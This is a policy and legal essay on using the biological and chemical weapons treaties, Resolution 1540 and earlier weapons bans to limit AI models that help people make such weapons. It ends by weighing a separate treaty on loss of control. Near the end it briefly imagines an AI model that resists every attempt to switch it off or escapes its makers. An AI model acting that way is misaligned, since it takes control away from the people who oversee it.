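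Governments have some freedom to treat publication as an export. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier obtain an export licence before publishing research on a modified bird flu virus. A district court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds. A state could require a similar licence for publishing model weights without breaking the BWC, though the BWC does not clearly oblige it to.

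A lone attacker's intent can be easier to prove than a government's. A ministry can hide its purpose behind a vaccine programme, while a person who has typed a plan into a chatbot may have left written evidence of it. It is less clear whether planning alone is a crime. The treaties require states to prohibit development and acquisition, and a person with a plan but no materials may have done neither. Some countries have filled this gap with terrorism laws, including Britain, which punishes preparation for a terrorist act.

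CWC Article VII requires each member to extend its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they are, so a member that has complied can prosecute a national who carries out an attack abroad. The requirement covers people but not companies, so a state need not regulate what its AI firms do abroad. In 1998 the OPCW found that only 18 national texts had extended the law to nationals abroad. Sweden had gone further and claimed the right to try offenders of any nationality for crimes committed anywhere.

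### Purpose against capability

A defence ministry that trains a model for a secret germ weapons programme breaks Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention even if the model turns out to be useless, because the ministry was trying to develop a biological weapon. A university that releases an excellent model for designing vaccines breaks neither treaty, even if the model could also guide a competent terrorist. A red line on uplift would forbid the university's release but might not cover the ministry's failed model.

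The two conventions cannot simply substitute for the red line, mainly because they forbid conduct based on its purpose, while the campaigners want to forbid a capability whatever the developer's purpose. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* combines the two approaches, because it would forbid anyone to deploy an AI system that either helps people to develop weapons of mass destruction or breaches the conventions. A ban on violating the conventions adds little for states that have already joined them. The ban on facilitating weapons development is new, and the legal authority cited beside it does not establish it.

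The objective half of the general purpose criterion applies to agents and chemicals, not to information. A lawyer might still build a capability rule by analogy, arguing that some abilities of an AI model, like 50 kilograms of nerve agent, can have no peaceful justification. The analogy works for a model trained only on weapons work. It works badly for general models, because knowledge of how a disease spreads is useful in the same form to a health ministry and an attacker, and there is no quantity of it to assess.

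The CWC's verification annex is a better precedent. It limits each member to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals, even if all of it is for medical research or testing gas masks. States accepted this ceiling for a short list of substances that have few peaceful uses and that an inspector can weigh. Drafters of an AI treaty could cite it to show that a limit can apply regardless of purpose, but they would have to find something about a model that is as easy to measure.

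Bijl and colleagues suggest another way around the problem of purpose. They would rate biological laboratories on four indicators, including negligence and transparency, and treat the absence of basic safeguards as a sign of intent. AI regulators might similarly suspect a developer that had released a biological design model without testing it or keeping records. Such suspicion is a sensible reason to investigate, which is how Bijl and colleagues would use their worst rating, but it would not prove a breach, because many careless people have no hostile purpose.

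### Whether knowing release is assistance

The word "assist" is the campaigners' best hope of finding an existing ban on uplift. Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model would give an amateur serious help with a chemical weapon. The company reports this to the government, which approves the release, though nobody involved wants an attack.

Several arguments suggest that the government has assisted one. The CWC's wording, "in any way" and "anyone", is about as broad as it could be. Under the ICRC's reading of the nuclear clause, an attack would not have to happen first. The general rule on complicity refers to knowledge, and a government that has read the test results knows a good deal. Some lawyers also read "assistance" broadly. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The prohibition on assistance, encouragement, or inducement* treats the term as having an established meaning and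 counted 40 states that assisted, encouraged or induced conduct contrary to the nuclear ban treaty in 2024.

The arguments on the other side are stronger. Assistance normally has a recipient, and knowing that somebody among millions of users may do harm is different from knowing about a particular weapons project. Moynihan (2016) calls the degree of knowledge or intent that Article 16 requires a "difficult issue", and according to the International Law Commission's commentary, the assisting state must intend to facilitate the wrongful act. If general foresight were enough, governments would be assisting chemical warfare whenever they allowed the sale of chlorine or chemistry textbooks.

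States have worried about this consequence before. During the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, the Netherlands asked for a definition of "assist" and Singapore called the clause "not clear", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty*. One concern was that the clause might disrupt unrelated trade. Similar clauses had been in disarmament treaties for decades by then, and some states still found the wording unclear, so it would be hard to defend the claim that their settled meaning extends to publishing software.

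The structure of the treaties also supports a narrow reading. BWC Article IV and CWC Article VII set out what governments must do about private conduct, and they would be almost unnecessary if a government "assisted" every private act it failed to stop. National courts may be cautious too. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court refused to apply the American chemical weapons law to a woman who spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car door and letterbox, although the law used the convention's broad definition.

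The most defensible view is that releasing a model counts as assistance only if the release is made with a specific recipient in mind, even when everybody knows that the model is dangerous. If an intelligence service warned that a named group was waiting for a state laboratory's model, and the laboratory published it anyway, the state would struggle to deny that it had helped the group. Under the BWC, it might still object that Article III does not forbid assistance to private groups.

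How much ignorance a developer can claim depends on the evidence of uplift, which has changed quickly. Sundaram reports that in a RAND exercise published in 2024, language models helped users with planning but gave no detailed instructions for a weapon, and that the US National Academies judged in March 2025 that AI tools could not yet create a pathogen. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model under stricter biological safeguards because they could not rule out that it would meaningfully help novices. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) concluded that even models released in 2024 had increased the risk, and that safety assessments were falsely reassuring because they assumed that amateurs would lack hands-on laboratory skill. No leading developer can now plausibly claim to be unaware of the danger, but this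 general awareness falls short of knowing which customer is dangerous.

National legislatures can settle the question for companies without waiting for an agreed meaning of "assist". Kiribati made it a crime to assist a chemical weapons offence recklessly as well as intentionally. Under such a law, a prosecutor would have to show only that a developer knowingly took an unjustified risk, not that it knew about the attacker. The CWC would not prevent a large AI-producing country from adopting the same standard.

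### Resolution 1540

The two conventions don't cover nuclear weapons, and they bind only the states that joined them. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) also covers nuclear weapons and binds every UN member, without ratification by national parliaments. Chatham House explains that the Council could impose binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter because it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace.

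The resolution is about non-state actors, meaning people and organisations that act without a state's lawful authority. It has three main commands:

- States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use these weapons.
- States must pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and against assisting or financing them.
- States must control the materials, equipment and technology involved, including at their borders.

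The ban on support closes the gap in BWC Article III, since a government that used an AI model to coach a terrorist group would be supporting it. The required laws cover lone attackers, whether they use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That coverage matters most for nuclear weapons, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly a set of promises between states. None of the three commands covers radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A separate 2005 treaty on nuclear terrorism covers them, and it requires members to punish anyone who possesses radioactive material with intent to kill or seriously injure people.

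The requirement to control technology is the most interesting one for AI. The resolution defines "related materials" as including technology that "could be used for the design, development, production or use" of the weapons. This definition covers technology based on what it can do, whatever its owner's purpose. The requirement is the nearest thing to an uplift rule in binding international law, although it obliges states only to control the technology, not to ban it.

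The same definition includes technology only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it, or if a state has put it on its national control list. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes how this works for biology, where many governments follow the lists of the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries. The resolution only "calls upon" states to develop lists when necessary.

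The United States came close to making the definition matter for AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list, but exempted published weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. While a model is on such a list, it can be argued that its government breaches Resolution 1540 if it fails to secure the weights or lets them leave the country unchecked. That argument becomes much weaker once the government takes the model off the list, and the resolution has no rule on when a government must put it back.

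## Adding AI limits to the biological and chemical weapons treaties

The biological and chemical weapons conventions do not tell governments what to do about an AI model, but their members could change that. They have five ways to do it:

| Route | Who decides | Votes needed | Possible effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed understanding | A conference of the members | Biological: consensus. Chemical: consensus or, failing that, two thirds of those voting | Clarifies that existing duties cover AI models |
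| National laws | Each legislature | Whatever national law requires | Bind developers directly |
| Amendment | The members | Biological: acceptance by a majority. Chemical: a majority of all members, with no vote against | Adds a new prohibition |
| Additional protocol | The states that negotiate it | Whatever they agree | Adds limits on models and a system of inspection |
| Scientific advice | A panel of experts | None from governments | Supplies evidence but creates no duty |

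### How an understanding can shape a treaty

The BWC's members meet about every five years to review it. Article XII, reproduced in UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires them to take new scientific and technological developments into account. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021), a guide to the review conferences, lists "additional understandings and agreements" among their purposes. An additional understanding states how the members interpret a provision.

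Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone who interprets a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. Such an agreement does not change the treaty's wording or require ratification by any parliament, but a court should read the treaty in light of it.

The BWC's members have already used a shared understanding to address an important omission in the treaty. Article I bans possession but does not mention use. The BWC Seventh Review Conference reaffirmed that hostile use is "effectively a violation of Article I", which is a sensible reading because nobody can use a weapon without first having it. Iran proposed a formal amendment in 1996 to add the word "use", but too few states accepted it. The understanding achieved much the same result as the amendment would have.

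In a declaration reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, members also stated that Article I applies to developments in microbiology, genetic engineering and genome studies, among other fields. A future conference could add AI to that list in a few words, but this would have little effect because Article I already covers pathogens designed with AI.

An understanding can only interpret the treaty. The members can agree that "use" is implicit in a ban on possession, but they cannot plausibly agree that a computer file is a "microbial or other biological agent". Article IV is more flexible because the "necessary measures" it requires can change with technology, so they could agree that controls on some AI models have become necessary.

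The choice of verb matters too. A conference that "agrees" that Article IV requires a measure is stating a shared view of the law, while one that only "encourages" states to take the measure implies that they are free not to.

The CWC has an easier procedure. Its members hold a conference every year and can vote when consensus fails. In 2021 they adopted an understanding, by 85 votes to 10, that police may not spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They could adopt an understanding on AI in the same way. But a vote over strong objections carries less weight as an interpretation of the treaty. In a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as an agreement between all the parties. If China or the United States voted against an understanding on AI, it could likewise argue that the parties had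 not all agreed.

### National laws, amendments and protocols

**National laws** are the most direct route, because only they bind a developer without further steps. They also need the fewest governments to act. A few countries host nearly all the developers of the most capable models, so good laws there would achieve more than a resolution supported by 150 states with no such developers. But each legislature can repeal its law, and a developer may move to a country that has none. The treaties can help by requiring member states to have such laws and by giving them a place to report on them.

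Amending the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is procedurally easier than commonly thought. Any member may propose an amendment, and no state has a veto. The amendment takes effect once a majority of members, roughly 95 states, have accepted it. But it binds only the states that accept it, so a country with large AI companies could decline it and remain a full member of the original treaty.

An amendment to the CWC, by contrast, eventually binds every member, including those that abstained, but a single vote against it at the amendment conference defeats it. If it passes, every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical changes to the annexes follow a simpler procedure, which members used in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists of controlled chemicals. They could use it again to add a new poison designed by an AI model, but a limit on the model itself would be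 hard to justify as a technical change.

An **additional protocol** is a separate treaty attached to an existing one. It could define which AI models are dangerous, limit their release and give inspectors access to developers, none of which the conventions do. It would bind only the states that ratified it.

The BWC's members spent years negotiating a protocol on verification. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft had articles on declarations, lists of agents, equipment, compliance and a new organisation, with many passages still in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The negotiations collapsed in 2001 when the United States refused to support the protocol. The draft dealt with laboratories and fermenters, which inspectors can visit, but a protocol on AI would also need rules for software that its owner can copy in minutes.

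### Two very different institutions

Scientific advice is the route with the least legal force and the fewest obstacles, but only one of the treaties has a permanent body to provide it.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A small support unit within the UN | The OPCW, with about 500 staff |
| Inspections | None | Regular inspections of declared sites |
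| Scientific advice | No standing body | A permanent Scientific Advisory Board |
| Main decisions | About every five years | Every year |

If members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed on a duty concerning AI, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could collect reports on it and help governments draft laws to implement it. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is too small to do much of this.

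However, the OPCW's advantage is only relative. Its inspectors can enter a factory that handles certain chemicals, but they have no right to enter an AI company or see its test results. The OPCW also depends on governments for money and political support. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

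### The OPCW's report on AI

In 2024 the OPCW's Director-General decided to set up a temporary working group on AI. Its fifteen members came from the Scientific Advisory Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Throughout 2025 they worked to identify the risks and opportunities that AI creates for carrying out the convention. The United States and the European Union helped pay for the work, and China hosted one of the three main meetings, in Shanghai.

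The resulting report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March. Its main finding on misuse is that AI tools reduce the time and skill needed to plan a chemical synthesis. Making a nerve agent used to require practical knowledge that chemists acquire through years of correcting failed reactions, as well as equipment and ingredients that are hard to get. AI tools can now propose a sequence of reactions and suggest suitable conditions. Some suppliers offer these tools to the public with little or no check on who uses them.

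The report cites a well-known experiment in which researchers set a commercial drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules. The model generated tens of thousands that it predicted would be very poisonous, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make these molecules, and turning one into a usable weapon would take much more work. The experiment shows that someone can easily reverse the purpose of a design tool, but it did not test how easily an amateur could carry out an attack.

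Automated laboratories may matter more in the long run. At a "cloud laboratory", a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiment. The report cites a RAND count of fifteen organisations that offer such services. A customer who combined one with an AI planning tool could in principle have a complex molecule made without buying the ingredients or touching the equipment. Governments have traditionally looked for chemical weapons programmes by monitoring purchases of chemicals and machinery, and the working group warns that this may now give them incomplete information.

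The report makes sixteen recommendations. Two are about monitoring the technology, and four are about outreach, including a list of suppliers of AI synthesis tools and a list of warning signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. Two are about training and partnerships for member states. The remaining eight concern the OPCW's own work, such as hiring data scientists and using AI to process the declarations that states submit.

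None of the sixteen recommendations proposes a limit on AI models. The report mentions three measures from the research literature that suppliers might take: checking users' identity, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before deployment. The corresponding recommendation is only that the OPCW raise awareness among suppliers and promote "active governance approaches".

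This should not be taken as a judgement that limits are unnecessary, because the group was asked about science. The report states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation of the findings by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, describes the analysis as "policy-neutral" and leaves political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

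The working group recommends that the OPCW explore AI tools that search for new routes to chemical weapons, especially routes that use uncontrolled ingredients, to find gaps in the convention's lists. This would complicate a red line on uplift, because a tool that did this well would have the ability that campaigners want to keep out of circulation. A ban on such models would need an exception for defensive work and someone to decide who qualifies.

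### The biological treaty's working group

The BWC's members created a working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven subjects, including science, verification and national laws, and may recommend legally binding measures. It must agree on its report by consensus and submit it to the next review conference, in 2027.

In December 2025, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events, a service that reports on the meetings. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that even the formally agreed paragraphs are provisional until the whole report is adopted. On the first day of the August session, some delegations publicly rejected what they had accepted in private.

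Delegates disagree about some of the hardest issues in the remaining text: when the treaty's new bodies should need consensus, who may pay for them, and how far a country may restrict exports of biological technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes export restrictions as deeply contested: some states want easier access to technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse a sale. An AI limit would raise the same dispute, because a government that withheld a biological model from foreign researchers would be restricting technology.

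Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and other delegations were also difficult in August. The United States wanted to delete a reference to a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that Chinese experts had helped to draft, and China resisted weakening the reference. If states cannot easily agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they would probably find it much harder to agree on a binding rule for commercial AI models.

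The most useful result for AI would be a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. By August the delegates had settled much of its design, including annual reports to all members and temporary groups on particular topics. One of those groups could study AI, as a temporary group at the OPCW did. The Chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, had opened the session by citing new viruses that researchers had designed with AI. He said that closing the gap between such abilities and their governance was "precisely why our work here matters".

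The draft itself is more cautious. The part on science in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025 version) does not name AI. It says that states should consider their national circumstances while developing the measures needed to prevent misuse of biology "arising from emerging and converging technologies". A government could cite this to support a law on AI models, but it could also cite its national circumstances as a reason not to pass one.

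The working group began its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish its work. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers", as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), he also said that AI and other advances were making the means to develop such weapons easier to obtain, and that the treaty had no permanent scientific body or way to verify compliance.

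Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement could take years to implement. The Chair warned that the 2027 conference might have to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise they could wait until the next conference in 2032.

### The American proposal to verify the treaty with AI

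President Trump surprised many specialists in September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The plan would have used AI to check on states, without adding any limits on AI models to the treaty.

The proposal was still a notable change of tone from the United States, which had ended the protocol negotiations in 2001. Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But Fluegel had seen no further action by early December 2025. An essay on a website about chemical and biological disarmament criticized the proposal in its title, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2025). At the working group's August 2026 session, the American delegation again questioned references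 to legally binding measures in the text on verification.

The technical problem is that the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI might help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for inconsistencies, but it cannot determine what a laboratory's director intends. Secret weapons programmes are also so rare that most of the system's alarms would be false, as with the vehicle classifier on busy roads. Suspicious sites would still need visits from inspectors, which the BWC does not have.

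Fluegel accepts most of this and recommends treating the speech as a political opening instead. Other members could, for example, invite the United States to supply AI tools that help poorer countries with disease research and with their reports under the treaty. That might make the United States more interested in the BWC, but it would not obviously make the country more willing to accept limits on American models. An administration that wants to export AI may well prefer fewer limits.

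### The case for using the existing treaties

Nearly every country belongs to both conventions. A new treaty would start with no members, and the United States, China or Russia might never join it. An understanding under the BWC would apply to all three at once, if none of them blocked it.

The conventions also rest on a strong taboo. Governments that disagree about almost everything else still deny having biological weapons, and none openly defends a right to them. A diplomat who proposes controls on AI models that help people make such weapons is asking states to protect a commitment they already profess. It would be much harder to persuade them that all powerful AI needs controls.

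Governments would not need a new forum either. Setting one up takes years and gives them a lot to argue about before they discuss AI limits. The OPCW already has a budget, a scientific board and regular contact with the chemical industry.

Most of these advantages have drawbacks. Because nearly every state belongs to the BWC and decisions require consensus, almost any government can block an agreement. States' strong taboo against germ weapons does not extend to releasing software. The existing forums were also built for other work. The OPCW report acknowledges that many important advances in AI come from outside chemistry and are particularly hard for an organisation of chemists to follow. Diplomats at BWC meetings have even less technical support, and some delegations have only one person available.

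Neither treaty gives a regular role to the companies that build general AI models. Chemical manufacturers have dealt with the CWC for decades because it requires governments to declare chemical plants and open them to inspection. An AI developer can ignore an invitation from the OPCW without breaking any law. Without the developers' cooperation, or a legal right to their test results, an international body would not know which models were dangerous until someone misused one.

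Finally, the treaties would cover only part of the problem, because the same model may help someone make a pathogen, build a nuclear device or attack a power grid. Nuclear weapons fall under a different treaty with its own agency, and no comparable disarmament treaty covers cyberattacks. A developer could face separate rules for each danger from a single product. This is inconvenient, but it isn't a good reason to leave out biology and chemistry, since governments already regulate a lorry's brakes and exhaust under different laws.

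### Lewis's objection

James Lewis thinks that the whole enterprise is unrealistic. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, which the Center for European Policy Analysis published in August, responded to calls for an agreement after American researchers used AI to design new viruses. He sets three conditions:

1. The major powers must see the same danger.
2. They must agree that it needs a joint response.
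3. They must keep the number of participants small.

He argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders a shared fear that led to a generation of arms control, and he sees nothing similar for AI. He thinks China believes it can manage the risk without slowing development, and that it might enter negotiations mainly to hold back the United States. He considers the United Nations too large to begin such talks.

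Lewis also doubts that AI has changed much. Biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, he writes, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI can improve their design without removing those disadvantages. The technology is also so widely useful that controls tend to be too broad. Negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can also grow bacteria.

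He is right that a detailed new agreement between the major powers is unlikely soon, and the working group's difficulties support him. History also supports his point about numbers, since the United States and the Soviet Union settled the text of the BWC between themselves in 1971 before other states joined. But that small negotiation led to a treaty with almost universal membership, so the example is a reason to start with a few states rather than to give up on an agreement.

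The BWC fits his first condition poorly because no biological equivalent of the Cuban crisis came before it. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. States found it relatively easy to ban weapons they did not much want. If Lewis is right that biological weapons remain unattractive to armies, governments should find it easier to agree on keeping AI from spreading them, because they would give up little.

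Lewis's argument about the difficulty of use also applies mainly to states. An army worries that a disease will spread back to its own population, but a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, or an attacker who expects to die, may not. Uplift matters most for these attackers. Lewis also writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but he overlooks Japan's use of plague in China during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

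On China, the OPCW's working group offers a small piece of contrary evidence. The United States helped fund the group and China hosted a meeting of it in Shanghai, even though the two countries were competing fiercely over AI. This suggests that talks can also produce the shared view of the risk that Lewis treats as a precondition for them. Studying a danger together is not the same as agreeing to limit it, however, and it would be naive to treat the Shanghai meeting as the start of a treaty.

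His objection mostly does not apply to the more modest routes. An agreed understanding would require China and the United States to accept that a duty they took on decades ago applies to a new tool. It would not require China to slow its AI industry or the United States to trust China.

### A sample understanding

The 2027 review conference could adopt something like this, in plainer words than diplomats would choose:

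> The Conference agrees that:
>
> 1. Article I covers any biological weapon, whatever part AI played in designing or making it.
> 2. A state may not use an AI system to develop such a weapon, or supply an AI system to any state, group or person for that purpose.
> 3. The "necessary measures" in Article IV include measures to stop AI systems from giving anyone substantial help in making such a weapon.
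> 4. Each state will therefore require developers to test their most capable models for this danger before release, and will give a public authority the power to delay or refuse the release.
> 5. Each state will report every year on what it has done.
> 6. Nothing here limits the use of AI for medicine or other peaceful purposes.

The paragraphs would differ a good deal in what they added to the law:

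| Paragraph | What it would bind states to do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new | Whether the model itself is ever illegal |
| 2 | Refuse AI help to private groups as well as states | How anyone would prove the purpose |
| 3 | Have some policy on AI models and biological weapons | What counts as "substantial help" |
| 4 | Pass a law on testing and release | Which models, which tests and what result is too dangerous |
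| 5 | Publish an account of that law | Whether the account is true |
| 6 | Nothing new | Where peaceful research ends |

The second paragraph would settle whether the BWC forbids helping private groups. The third would be the most important, because a government could no longer argue that Article IV is only about laboratories and germs, and one that had done nothing about AI would be in breach.

Suppose two members carry out the fourth paragraph. One creates an inspectorate with its own biologists. They test a new model, find that it can guide a novice past the hardest steps, and block its release until the company fixes this. The other accepts a one-page letter in which the company declares its model safe. Both governments have a law, a test and an authority, so both could claim to comply. A member that suspected the second government of negligence could complain to the UN Security Council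 under Article VI of the BWC, but any of the five permanent members could veto action.

A sceptical government would probably attack the fourth paragraph as a disguised amendment, because it prescribes measures that Article IV leaves each state to choose. Its defenders could reply that the 2011 conference had already described the laws it wanted on access to dangerous agents, but the conference called for those laws without declaring that the treaty required them. The most likely compromise would replace "will require" with "is encouraged to require", which would reduce the only specific duty on developers to a recommendation.

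The conference would also need somewhere to put the text, since the members dropped the usual place for understandings, the article-by-article review, in 2022.

Even if every state adopted the draft unchanged, it would not amount to the red line that campaigners propose. A company could still train and keep a dangerous model without releasing it. Models whose weights people had already downloaded would stay in circulation. The CWC's members would have to adopt a separate text for chemical weapons, and nuclear weapons would need another. Nothing in the draft's six paragraphs would stop a company from releasing a model that had no knowledge of biology but resisted every attempt to switch it off.

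## Earlier bans and a separate treaty on loss of control

A ban on a model like that would need a treaty of its own. No existing legal principle obliges states to make one, but they can agree on a ban without such a principle. In its *Nicaragua* judgment of 1986, the ICJ held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. Lawyers usually cite this to show that states may arm themselves as they please, but it also confirms that consent is enough to create a limit. For example, a treaty between France and Spain banning electric scooters would be valid even if neither government gave a reason for it.

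### What consent can and cannot do

A few rules limit what states may agree to. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule that no state may set aside, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. It is also void if one state obtained another's consent by threatening unlawful force. A UN member's duties under the UN Charter override its duties under any other treaty. An agreement not to build uncontrollable AI would break none of these rules, although enforcing it violently might.

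States can withhold consent to a treaty or, often, withdraw it later, but customary international law can still bind such states. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Geneva Protocol was meant for wars between countries, yet the UN Security Council condemned the attack as a violation of international law.

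North Korea's bomb was a harder case because North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). No accepted rule of customary law forbids a state to acquire nuclear weapons, so if the withdrawal was valid, general international law did not prohibit North Korea from acquiring them. The Security Council had to impose a new obligation after the first North Korean test in 2006.

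A principle can also help judges interpret a treaty. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a company trains ten smaller models and merges them into one. A court would probably find a breach if the preamble states that the treaty's purpose is to keep AI under human control, but the company would have a better case if the preamble mentions only the cost of an arms race. However, a clearly stated purpose is enough to guide the court, even if it was not law before the treaty.

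Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, argues that a treaty among a few leading AI states would be quicker to conclude but would lack legitimacy, because the harm from an accident would spread beyond their borders. Baker proposes letting every state join and committing the founders to work towards a global agreement. The precedent is the 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included such a pledge. The accord never entered into force, but the Chemical Weapons Convention followed three years later.

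### What six earlier treaties relied on

Governments have banned weapons for very different reasons, and the bans differ just as much in scope.

| Treaty | Main reason in the text | Use | Transfer | Possession | Development | Had harm occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Condemnation by "civilised" opinion | Banned in war | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Yes for gas, hardly for germs |
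| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The danger of nuclear war | Not covered | Banned | Banned, except for five states | Manufacture banned, except for five states | Yes, in 1945 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The conscience of mankind, and disarmament | Banned by a later understanding | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes, in China |
| Blinding lasers protocol (1995) | None of its own; the parent treaty cites unnecessary suffering | Banned | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | No confirmed battlefield use |
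| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Civilian casualties and humanitarian law | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes, every week |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Humanitarian consequences and humanitarian law | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Yes, in 1945 and in tests |

The Mine Ban Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty rest most openly on humanitarian principles. Both cite distinction, the rule against unnecessary suffering, and public conscience. The NPT, by contrast, is a security bargain that lets five states keep the weapons it denies to everyone else. Its negotiators had good reason not to rely on a principle that nuclear weapons are inhumane, because it would have applied to those five states too.

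The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention combine moral language with self-interest. The protocol's preamble credits civilised opinion, but Britain and other states reserved the right to retaliate, so much of the restraint came from fear of the enemy's gas. The convention's preamble calls the use of germs as weapons repugnant to conscience, but the American government had already decided that it did not need them.

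A strong principle is evidently not enough to get powerful states to join a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed the nuclear ban treaty, whereas the NPT has about 190 members, including all five of the states it allows to keep such weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ban treaty requires those five to disarm while the NPT lets them put it off. It is still a warning for AI, because the United States and China might well accept a bargain that let them keep building the most capable models and stopped everyone else. Such a bargain would do little to prevent loss of control, since the risk is greatest in their own laboratories.

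A state that leaves the Mine Ban Treaty is still bound by the rule of distinction, which forbids it to scatter mines without regard for civilians. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice of withdrawal. They may now make and lay anti-personnel mines again, but that rule still applies to them. Less law would bind a state that left a treaty on loss of control. The no-harm rule would require it to take care, but it could resume building the systems the treaty had banned.

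### The ban on blinding lasers

Advocates of early action on AI usually cite the blinding lasers protocol, because states adopted it before any army was known to have used the weapon in battle. By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and a similar device could burn a soldier's retina from a kilometre away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the ICRC held expert meetings on it between 1989 and 1991.

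The experts considering a ban on blinding lasers faced the objection that armies may lawfully kill enemy soldiers, so it was not obvious why blinding them should be forbidden. Supporters of a ban relied on the rule against unnecessary suffering. They argued that a burnt retina does not heal, and that an army can put a soldier out of action without disabling him for life. The lawyers did not agree that this already made the weapon illegal, so supporters used the rule to argue for a new treaty.

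Events in 1995 led to a ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, and a Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale. In September the Pentagon, which had resisted a ban, announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently. The CCW's members adopted the protocol in Vienna six weeks later.

The protocol is narrow. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, and it defines blindness by a score on an eye chart. States may still develop and store these weapons. A gunner who accidentally blinds someone while disabling a tank's sights does not break the ban, although armies must take feasible precautions to avoid such injuries.

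The 1995 ban on blinding lasers differs from a ban on dangerous AI in several ways. Armies gave up very little in 1995, because they kept their rangefinders, their guided bombs and every other means of stopping an enemy soldier. A government that renounced the most capable AI would give up enormous commercial and military value. Generals also had a selfish reason to support the laser ban, since a poor enemy could have blinded their own troops with a cheap device. Uncontrollable AI would endanger its makers too, but a government has to believe in that danger before it can act on it, and the danger is much harder to demonstrate than the damage a laser does to an eye.

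The wording of the blinding-laser ban is an even worse fit for AI. No company designs a system in order to lose control of it, so a treaty that banned AI "specifically designed" to escape would apply to almost no one. A ban on use also protects people from lasers because a laser harms them only when someone uses it, whereas an AI system may do damage during a test, before its makers have decided whether to use it.

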